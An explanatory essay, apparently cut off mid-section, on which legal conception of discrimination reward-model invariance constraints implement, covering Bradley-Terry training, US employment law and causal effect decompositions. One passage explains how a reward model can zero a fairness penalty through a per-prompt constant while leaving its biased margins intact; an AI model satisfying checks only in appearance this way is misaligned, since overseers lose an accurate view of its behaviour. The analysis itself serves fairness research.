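# Which legal conception of discrimination a reward invariance constraint implements

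## Reward models and what it means to make them ignore a group

A reward model is software that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher when people would be more likely to prefer that answer. Chatbot developers use it because human judges are too slow and expensive to rate millions of answers. They train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the chatbot's language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

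Reward models often learn patterns that their designers did not intend. Some give higher scores to longer or more flattering answers, and some give a different score when the text mentions a woman instead of a man, or a Black person instead of a white one. Researchers have responded with invariance constraints, which are training rules that penalise a model when its scores or answers vary with a chosen attribute. Discrimination law has several older conceptions of what it means to disregard a person's race or sex, and they sometimes conflict. So a constraint implements some conception of discrimination, whether or not its designers had one in mind.

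An employer might paste a résumé into a chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists candidate screening among the routine uses of language models in recruitment. If the model recommends women less often than men, their first names may be lowering their scores. Two-year gaps in employment may also be lowering them, if the women in the pool have more such gaps.

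The law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice, such as marking down employment gaps, falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity by showing that it is job-related and needed for the business. A constraint that removes the influence of applicants' names on the reward but still lets employment gaps lower it would help an employer accused of disparate treatment, but might do nothing for one accused of disparate impact.

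### How a reward model learns from pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model. Developers collect prompts, generate two answers to each prompt $x$, and have people mark the better one. The chosen answer is written $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number $r(x,y)$.

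The link between these numbers and the human choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average, over all the pairs in the data, of

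$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both answers get the same score, the formula gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss for that pair is about 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the optimiser changes the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

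Now add a constant $c(x)$ to every reward under one prompt. Inside the loss the constant appears twice with opposite signs:

$$\big[r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change how well a reward model fits its training data. A model that scores two answers 5 and 3 fits exactly as well as one that scores them 105 and 103, and the constant can be different for every prompt. The training data therefore give meaning only to the reward margin, the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward modelling as logistic regression on reward differences and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

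The constant also cancels in the common variants. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models with a loss that required a wider gap between scores where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, and some developers fit a whole ranking of answers at once. The constant does not cancel in what Lambert calls outcome reward models, which are trained on answers labelled individually as right or wrong, but these are used mainly for mathematics and similar tasks.

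Two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name make two different prompts. If the answer "advance" scores 4 under one name and 3 under the other, the reward model may favour the first applicant, or it may score every answer to the first prompt one point higher, including "reject". Telling these apart requires comparing the margin between "advance" and "reject" under each name.

### How the score shapes the language model

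The language model in training is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

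Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional network to predict the reward, and it raises the probability of whatever did better than predicted. It stops pushing a probability further once it has left a small band around its old value. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use such a network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, often about 16, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation. An answer gains probability if it scores above the group's average, and GRPO never compares it with answers to other prompts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore has no effect on the policy, but a shift that favours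 some answers over others does.

In the applicant's case one can write down what the margin does. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective above, which in practice it only approaches, then for a résumé $x$

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{advance}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{reject}\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{advance}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{reject}\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,\text{advance}) - r(x,\text{reject})}{\beta}$$

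So the reward margin works like a hiring score in an older screening system, where a higher score improves the applicant's odds. But the final odds also depend on the odds under the reference model. If the reference model was already biased against women, a reward model with identical margins for men and women would leave that bias in place. A constraint on the reward model limits what this stage of training adds, but does not guarantee that the resulting decisions are unbiased.

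### Where race or sex gets in

A protected attribute can reach the reward through the user, a third person whom the prompt is about, the wording of an answer, or the annotators who supplied the preferences. These routes are easy to confuse, and discrimination law covers them very unevenly. American law has separate statutes for employment, credit and housing. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that discrimination doctrines fit decisions that allocate something, such as a job or a loan, but that much of what chatbots produce allocates nothing.

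The job applicant is a third person outside the conversation, and the employer will act on the model's answer. Zollo and colleagues treat existing law as directly applicable here, since a language model that picks candidates for interview does the same job as a human screener or an older classifier. Researchers can also test the language model with the methods they used on human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of résumés, using a paired design borrowed from field experiments on racial discrimination. The direction of the racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Correcting a reward model by adding a fixed bonus for the group presumed to lose out is therefore risky, because the presumption may hold only for older models.

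Things are less clear with the user. A chatbot may know a user's name from its memory feature, or guess at sex or race from what the user writes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness to the user "first-person" fairness, as distinct from the "third-person" fairness owed to people whom a system ranks. They replayed real opening messages with different stored names and compared the responses. They argue that people use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, so most of the risk of unfair treatment falls on users. Most of this treatment is also outside the statutes, since nobody has refused Mary a job or a loan if she gets a duller project suggestion than John. The exception would be a user who is also the applicant, such as a borrower asking a bank's chatbot what she qualifies for. The case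 for applying credit law there looks strong.

The wording of an answer can signal a group even when nothing about the user or anyone in the prompt does. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put "I am a woman." in front of one copy of an answer and "I am a man." in front of another. A reward model that they had trained on posts from a legal-advice forum ranked the first copy higher about 90 per cent of the time. Both copies answer the same prompt, so the difference between their scores is a true margin, and on the merits it should be zero. Nobody writes answers this way, and Kumar and colleagues present the prefixes only as a diagnostic tool.

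Dialect is a more natural signal. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) translated a standard test set into African American Language and ran 17 reward models on both versions. Agreement with human preferences was 4 percentage points lower on average for the translated version, and all 17 models gave higher scores to the completions in White Mainstream English. On pairs where people had written both versions, only six of the 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, so some of the difference in scores probably comes from stilted machine translation. However, the test with human-written text had to leave the prompt empty, which may also have distorted the scores.

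Discrimination law is hard to apply to wording. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) explains that the law compares a practice with what a neutral process would have done, and there is no agreed neutral text to compare generated prose with. The law can apply to wording when the person being judged wrote the scored text, for instance if an employer had a reward model grade applicants' writing samples.

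Annotators' choices are the only evidence about quality that a reward model gets, and Mire and colleagues note that developers disclose little about who the annotators are. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for them either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions and adds that practice often violates these assumptions. The employer's decision does not depend on an annotator's own race or sex, so the statutes do not protect annotators in this role. But their beliefs about women with employment gaps can affect the applicant's margin. The legal question would then concern the decision about her, and the annotators' prejudice would be part of the explanation for that decision.

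### What a constraint adds to the loss

Nearly all invariance constraints on reward models have one general form. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}}(r) + \lambda\,\Omega_A(r)$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $A$ is the attribute, and $\Omega_A$ is a penalty that equals zero when the rewards satisfy the chosen condition and grows as they depart from it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fit to the human preferences the developer will give up for this. With a finite weight the penalty usually ends up small instead of zero. In Wang and colleagues' version the developer fixes $\lambda$ by hand. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, let the training procedure raise it for as long as the disparity exceeds a stated tolerance. Demir and colleagues put the added term in the training of the policy and leave the reward model as it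 is.

These designs also differ in what they penalise. Wang and colleagues compare the distributions of raw rewards, while Choi and colleagues compare preference probabilities, which depend only on the margin. If the penalty depends only on average raw rewards and the prompt reveals the group, the reward model can use the free constant to bring the penalty to zero, by raising every score under one group's prompts by the same amount. The margins don't change, so the policy learns exactly what it would have learned without the constraint.

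When researchers say a reward model should ignore a group, they most often mean counterfactual invariance, which requires a score to stay the same when the attribute changes and everything it does not cause is held fixed. Wang and colleagues write this as $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$, where $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer that would have existed had the attribute been $z$. They apply the same mathematics to length, flattery and demographic groups. For a job applicant, the hard part is determining $T(z')$. If she had been a man, it is unclear whether only the name on the résumé would differ or the employment gap would too.

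Constraints that make a reward model ignore a group fall into three families. The first changes only the mention of the group. The developer replaces a woman's name with a man's, leaves every other word alone, and penalises any change in the score or the answer. The second makes rewards statistically independent of group, so that the scores of the men and the women in the data have the same distribution, whatever caused them to differ. The third removes chosen causal paths. The developer draws a diagram of how sex influences the score, marks some paths as unacceptable, perhaps the one through the name, and keeps others, perhaps the one through relevant experience. Statistics cannot determine which paths to keep, and justifying that choice in a hiring case is close to what an employer has to argue when it pleads business necessity.

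## What American discrimination law tests for

The main American law on discrimination in hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Its central ban, in section 2000e-2 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, has two paragraphs for employers. Under the first, an employer may not fire, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate against any individual "because of" one of these attributes. Under the second, an employer may not classify workers or applicants in a way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" anyone of opportunities for the same reason. Courts based the doctrine of disparate treatment on the first paragraph and the doctrine of disparate impact mostly on the second.

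The two theories were not originally distinct. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) describes courts from 1965 to 1976 as making employers justify barriers to Black workers with little regard to motive. It dates the split to the 1977 Supreme Court case *Teamsters v. United States*. Today a plaintiff can argue either theory or both, but has to prove different things for each.

### Disparate treatment

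The clearest case is a rule that names a group. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Congress left a narrow exception for sex, religion and national origin, but not for race, where the attribute is a "bona fide occupational qualification" that the business reasonably needs to operate. The statute also rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. A hiring rule that marks down applicants of one race is therefore unlawful however well race predicts job performance.

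An employer can discriminate intentionally without wishing to harm either sex. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), three employers had fired workers for being gay or transgender, and argued that they had nothing against men or women as such. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, answered that it is enough to deliberately treat a person worse because of that person's sex. He relied on *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), about a company that hired fathers of young children but refused mothers. It did not help the company that it could truthfully have called this a rule about motherhood, or that it favoured women in hiring overall.

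The words "because of" require a causal test. An attribute is a "but-for" cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. To check this, the Court in *Bostock* said to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A decision can have several but-for causes. If a crash happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, both mistakes are but-for causes, and an employer cannot avoid liability by pointing to another reason for its decision. Since 1991, a plaintiff can also win by showing that the attribute was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. An employer who proves that it would have done so does not have to pay damages.

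The applicant's sex was a but-for cause of her rejection if the employer would have advanced a man with the same résumé, including the two-year gap in employment, but not if it would have rejected him too. Gorsuch similarly says that Title VII has no bearing when an employer fires a woman for lateness and would have fired a late man as well. So a penalty on gaps that applies to everyone passes this test, even if most people with gaps are women.

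Changing only the employee's sex requires choosing what stays the same. The majority in *Bostock* compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and only the man would lose his job. The employers compared a gay man with a gay woman, and they would have fired both. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the majority held fixed whom the employee was attracted to, while the employers held fixed whether the employee was gay. Gorsuch rejected the employers' version mainly because the statute protects individuals, so treating men and women equally as groups is not a defense. For example, an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has discriminated against each of them.

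He also argued that an employer can be liable even if it never learns an applicant's protected attribute. Suppose an application form has a single box to tick if the applicant is "either black or Catholic", and the employer hires nobody who ticks it. The employer doesn't know any applicant's race, but its rule still depends on race. Hiding a protected attribute from a decision-maker or a model is therefore not a complete defence.

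### Why a true average is no excuse

*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) is the most important case here for people who build statistical models. The U.S. Supreme Court described an employer with about 2,000 women and 10,000 men, whose mortality tables showed that the women would live a few years longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more. The Department therefore made women contribute more from their wages than men in the same position. The Society of Actuaries' *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy* (1978) puts the difference at 15 per cent.

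Nobody disputed the mortality tables, and Justice John Paul Stevens began his opinion for the Court by accepting that women as a class live longer than men. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the practice unlawful, because it read the statute as protecting fairness to individuals. On that reading, a true generalisation about a class cannot justify disadvantaging a member whom it does not fit, and some of the women who paid the extra 15 per cent would die as early as the average man.

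Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented from this part of the ruling, replied that insurers had used tables divided by sex since at least 1843 and had repeatedly confirmed their accuracy. He argued that an employer cannot know when any particular worker will die, so it is rational to rely on the group, as all statistical prediction does. The majority did not deny this, but held that an employer may not use sex to make such predictions. By the same reasoning, an employer who lowered every woman's score because women in its records had left their jobs sooner would break the law even if the records were accurate. The law is much less clear when a model learns this kind of pattern without anyone planning it, since *Manhart* concerned a rule that people had written down.

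### Proving intent without a confession

Few employers write such rules down now. A rejected applicant usually has only circumstantial evidence, which courts assess using a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, was laid off by an aircraft manufacturer and then joined civil rights protests against the company. When he applied for an advertised mechanic's job there, the company rejected him and cited the protests.

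The procedure has three stages. First, the applicant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he applied for an open job and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. This rules out the two most common innocent explanations, a lack of skill and a lack of vacancies. Next, the employer has to offer a legitimate reason and produce some evidence for it, but does not have to prove that it was the real reason. The applicant then has to persuade the court that the reason is a pretext for discrimination, and he loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

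Lawyers and some judges have criticised this procedure for years. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to revisit it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*, so it still applies.

Nobody could send Green back to the same hiring manager as a white man, and the stages make up for that missing experiment. With a language model, one can run something close to it, as Gao and colleagues did with their paired résumés. A plaintiff with access to the model could obtain evidence of causation that Green could not have had, though that evidence would still leave open whether anybody intended the result.

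A rule that mentions no group can also be intentional discrimination if the people who wrote it meant it to hurt one. How to prove that intent is unsettled. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports on a challenge to the admissions policy of four selective schools in Maryland. Parents say the district designed a neutral policy to disadvantage Asian American children. The case was dismissed because those children were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants, and the Supreme Court will now decide whether a group in this position must show that the policy harmed it disproportionately. The defendant is a school district, not an employer, but the decision may affect how courts treat other neutral rules suspected of a discriminatory purpose.

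### Disparate impact

The theory of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971; text at FindLaw). Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII took effect, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. In 1965 it dropped that restriction but began requiring a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. From the day Title VII took effect, it also required two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor.

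These rules applied to everyone. But in North Carolina, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. In another case, where an employer had used a set of tests that included the same two, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 6 per cent of Black candidates. White employees without diplomas, hired before Duke required one, were doing their jobs well and winning promotion. The company had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance. A vice president testified that the company had expected them to improve the general quality of the workforce.

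The Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers. It left in place the lower courts' finding of no intent to discriminate, but held that a practice that excludes a minority and has not been shown to relate to the job is unlawful even if the employer meant well. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an employer's tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. According to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the decision required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity and left them with the burden of persuading the court that the practice had no business justification. Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil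 Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII, as section 2000e-2(k). A case under that section can go through three steps.

#### The plaintiff proves a disparity and its cause

The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. But under the U.S. Code, the plaintiff may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". A reward model that turns an entire résumé into a single number may well qualify, although an employer could reply that one can test the effect of a résumé gap by deleting it.

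According to the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains, the plaintiff must also compare the people selected with the people who were qualified and available for the job, not with the population at large. Courts usually want a statistically significant disparity, meaning that chance would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time.

Many engineers know this step only through the four-fifths rule. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and that the employer advances 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 30 per cent, and their ratio is

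$$\frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

Since 0.6 is below 0.8, the difference counts as evidence of adverse impact under the rule. If the employer had advanced 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, and the difference would not have counted as such evidence.

The four-fifths rule is a rough guide and does not define liability. If an employer advances five of 10 men and three of 10 women, the ratio is again 0.6, but chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. If it advances 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 45 per cent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) criticize machine-learning papers for relying far too heavily on the rule. They also write, mistakenly, that the Supreme Court endorsed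 it in *Griggs*. That opinion contains no threshold, and the rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. One of the four, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), is now close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

A selection-rate ratio below four-fifths, or a statistically significant disparity, satisfies only the first step of the plaintiff's case, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 may still have acted lawfully.

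#### The employer proves the practice is justified

If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", unless it proves that the practice did not cause the disparity. The statute does not define either requirement, and how much an employer must show is disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that any rational business purpose is enough, but its reading does not bind the courts.

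The natural evidence for the penalty on employment gaps would be records showing that people with long gaps do this job worse. An employer who relied on a reward model would have trouble supplying such evidence, because a reward model's accuracy is usually measured by how often it agrees with the annotators, not by how well applicants turn out to do the work. Much like Duke's vice president, the employer would be relying on judgment without evidence that it predicts job performance.

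#### The plaintiff offers an alternative

An employer who proves business necessity still loses if the plaintiff shows that another practice would serve the employer's legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. In the applicant's case, the alternative might be a short work sample instead of a penalty for employment gaps.

How effective the alternative must be is contested. When the Office of Legal Counsel quotes this part of the statute, it inserts "an equally effective" in square brackets, but those words are not in the statute. Congress referred instead to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The difference could decide cases about models, because a developer who trains one reward model with several values of the weight $\lambda$ from the first section gets several alternatives, each with a somewhat smaller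 disparity and a somewhat worse fit. Nearly all of them fail if an alternative must be exactly as effective.

### What the burdens of proof do

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, so whether a hiring practice is lawful can depend on which fact is in doubt. If it is unclear whether the gap penalty caused the disparity, the employer wins. If the penalty did cause it but it is unclear whether gaps matter for the job, the applicant wins. If gaps do matter but it is unclear whether a work sample would do as well, the employer wins.

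A training constraint has no comparable process of proof. The penalty $\Omega_A$ pushes some quantity towards zero whether or not anyone has shown that the quantity reflects discrimination, and it applies before there is an applicant, a job or a complaint. A developer who exempts the effect of experience from the penalty assumes what an employer would have to prove in court, while one who exempts nothing assumes the opposite. This is one reason to be careful with the claim that a constraint "satisfies" disparate impact, since at most it can create conditions in which a plaintiff would fail at a given step.

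### Lending and housing

Lenders and landlords are subject to other statutes, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Both forbid disparate treatment, but they protect additional attributes. For example, a lender may not treat a borrower worse because of marital status, and a landlord may not refuse a family because it has children.

The larger difference is in disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted the theory for housing in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, but stressed that the plaintiff must trace the disparity to the defendant's policy. The theory has weaker legal support in lending, where it has rested on regulations and lower courts' decisions. Bains notes that the three steps are broadly similar across most of these statutes, but that the exact standards and the allocation of burdens vary by statute and court. None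 of these statutes has a provision as detailed as section 2000e-2(k).

### Two ideas of what the law is for

Scholars see two purposes behind these tests. Chien and colleagues, following a 2003 article by the law professors Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel, call them anticlassification and antisubordination. Under anticlassification, any difference in treatment based on a protected attribute is discrimination, whichever group it favours. Under antisubordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that sometimes means taking group membership into account.

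Anticlassification favours the disparate treatment test. Under *Manhart* and *Bostock*, the test is whether an individual would have fared differently if they were of another sex, and an employer cannot defend itself with figures for the group. Constitutional law also tends to favour this test. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, not private employers, and since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a neutral law does not violate it merely because it burdens one race more than another. The Court later described the guarantee as one of "equal laws, not equal results".

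The antisubordination principle supports disparate impact liability. Duke Power's diploma rule applied to every worker alike, but it kept most Black workers in the department where the company had put them when it discriminated openly. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an employer cannot keep even a neutral practice if it serves to "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination.

This pairing is only approximate, though. One can defend disparate impact on anticlassification grounds, as a way of catching hidden intent, and the Office of Legal Counsel says that this is all it can lawfully be. *Griggs* is hard to read that way, since Duke Power lost without any finding of discriminatory intent. But the doctrine also requires much less than antisubordination would. A job-related practice remains lawful, however large the disparity, unless the plaintiff finds a better one. Title VII also states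 explicitly that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a workforce imbalance.

The two purposes conflict most sharply once an employer knows about a disparity. Suppose the employer who advanced 50 men and 30 women wants to reduce the difference. Adding points to the women's test scores would violate a separate ban in Title VII on adjusting scores by group, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion test because of its racial results. Dropping the penalty on gaps for everyone looks safer, since no applicant's treatment would then depend on sex. Someone who holds the antisubordination view would welcome this change, but someone who holds the other view might object if the employer made it to advance more women. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the latter position about race, and considers even a race-neutral change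 intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

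## Total, direct and path-specific effects and the legal tests they are matched to

In *Bostock*, both sides imagined changing the employee's sex but disagreed about what should stay the same. Statisticians who study cause and effect have a separate formula for each choice. Suppose a court imagines a rejected applicant as a member of another race. It could leave the résumé alone, or it could also change whatever the applicant's race had brought about, such as an address in a poorer part of town. The first comparison gives the direct effect of race on the decision, and the second gives the total effect. Researchers usually match the direct effect to disparate treatment. They match disparate impact to the part of the gap between groups that has no justified cause.

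### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly influence the second. The standard example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 34 per cent of female applicants, but the rates within departments were about the same (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The diagram has an arrow from sex to department and another from department to admission. The dispute is whether a third arrow runs directly from sex to admission.

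The overall gap cannot settle that dispute. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives simplified examples of two universities that both admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. At the first, men are 20 points more likely to choose a science department, and choosing science raises the chance of admission by 70 points, which gives men an advantage of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. At the second, the department makes no difference and the university itself favours men by 14 points. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department would distinguish the two cases, provided that nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of department and the decision. An analyst states such assumptions by omitting arrows from the causal diagram, since a missing arrow rules out an influence while a drawn one only allows for it.

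Each variable in the diagram also has an equation that computes it from the variables that point to it and from unrecorded background factors. To intervene on a variable, the analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value. If $X$ is the protected attribute and $Y$ the outcome, $Y_x$ is the value $Y$ would take if $X$ were set to $x$. (This notation is standard in the field and unrelated to a reward model's prompt $x$ and answer $y$.) Nobody can reassign a person's race, so when $X$ is race, $Y_x$ describes a hypothetical world, and some critics doubt that such a world is meaningful.

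Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, which sorts all the variables into four groups:

- $X$ is the protected attribute.
- $Z$ contains background variables, such as age, which $X$ does not cause but which may differ between groups.
- $W$ contains mediators, such as experience, which $X$ may influence and which may influence the outcome.
- $Y$ is the outcome.

Arrows run from $X$ to $W$ and $Y$, from $Z$ to $W$ and $Y$, and from $W$ to $Y$. A dashed double-headed line between $X$ and $Z$ means that they are associated through some history outside the model. For example, China's one-child policy mainly affected cities and raised the share of boys there, so sex became associated with location even though a person's sex did not determine where they lived.

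The template saves work because the average effects defined below are the same whichever way the arrows run within $W$ or within $Z$. But the analyst still has to decide which group each variable belongs to and assume that no other unrecorded causes link the groups.

### A reward margin with four terms

Suppose that a reward model scores résumés, and that its margin for "advance" over "reject" is

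$$Y = 0.10\times\text{group} + 0.10\times\text{years of experience} + 0.60\times\text{neighbourhood} + 0.01\times\text{age}$$

Group is a race, coded 0 or 1, and neighbourhood equals 1 for applicants who live in the favoured part of town. Because of their group, members of group 1 have on average two more years of experience, and they live in the favoured neighbourhood with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3. They are also five years older on average, for reasons that group does not cause. Experience and neighbourhood are therefore mediators, and age is a background variable. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that age does not affect experience and that neither affects where people live. With some starting values filled in, the averages are:

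| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Years of experience | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Favoured neighbourhood | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Age | 35 | 40 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average margin | 1.13 | 1.78 | 0.65 | | 0.65 |

The gap of 0.65 is large. If two applicants had the same odds of advancing under the reference model, and training reached its exact optimum with $\beta = 1$, the applicant whose margin was 0.65 higher would have nearly twice the other's odds of advancing.

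### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect compares the average outcome if everybody belonged to group 1 with the average if everybody belonged to group 0:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

Experience and neighbourhood change with group, while age stays the same in both worlds, so its contribution cancels. The total effect here is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60.

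The natural direct effect changes group but leaves each person's mediators at the values they would have had in group 0:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,W_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

The first term describes an applicant whom the reward model treats as a member of group 1, but who has the experience and address of someone in group 0. Only the first term of the margin changes, so the direct effect is 0.10. An effect is direct only relative to a particular diagram. An analyst with no record of neighbourhood would leave it out of $W$ and get a direct effect of 0.40.

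The natural indirect effect does the opposite. It keeps group at 0 for the reward model and gives each person the mediators they would have had in group 1:

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0,\,W_{x_1}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

The indirect effect is 0.50. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because the margin is a plain sum. If the reward model also added 0.05 more reward for each year of experience in group 1, the direct effect would rise to 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.40 and the indirect effect would stay at 0.50, but the total effect would be 1.00. The total would exceed the sum of the two effects by 0.10 because the higher rate also applies to group 1's two extra years, which matters only when group and experience change together.

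The usual remedy is to measure the indirect effect backwards, starting in group 1 and returning the mediators to their group 0 values:

$$\text{TE} = \text{NDE} - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,W_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}]\big)$$

The bracket is now −0.60, and 0.40 + 0.60 gives the right total. This counts the missing 0.10 as indirect. Plečko and Bareinboim average over the two possible orders, which splits the 0.10 evenly between direct and indirect. A lawyer might prefer to count all of it as direct, since the reward model scores the same year of work differently by race.

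An indirect effect can lump together a path that an employer could defend and one that it could not. A path-specific effect separates them by changing group only along chosen paths. If $E$ is experience and $N$ is neighbourhood, the effect through experience is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0,\,E_{x_1},\,N_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}] = 0.10 \times 2 = 0.20$$

and the effect through neighbourhood, which exchanges the roles of $E$ and $N$, is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. The paths separate cleanly because neither mediator affects the other. If living in the favoured neighbourhood also helped people find their first jobs, one path would run from group through neighbourhood to experience and then to the margin, and somebody would have to decide whether to treat it as an effect of experience or of neighbourhood.

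### Splitting the observed gap

None of these effects is what an employer would see in its records, which is the difference between the group averages. Plečko and Bareinboim split that difference into a direct, an indirect and a spurious part. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, write the same formula in averages, which suits a continuous score such as a reward margin:

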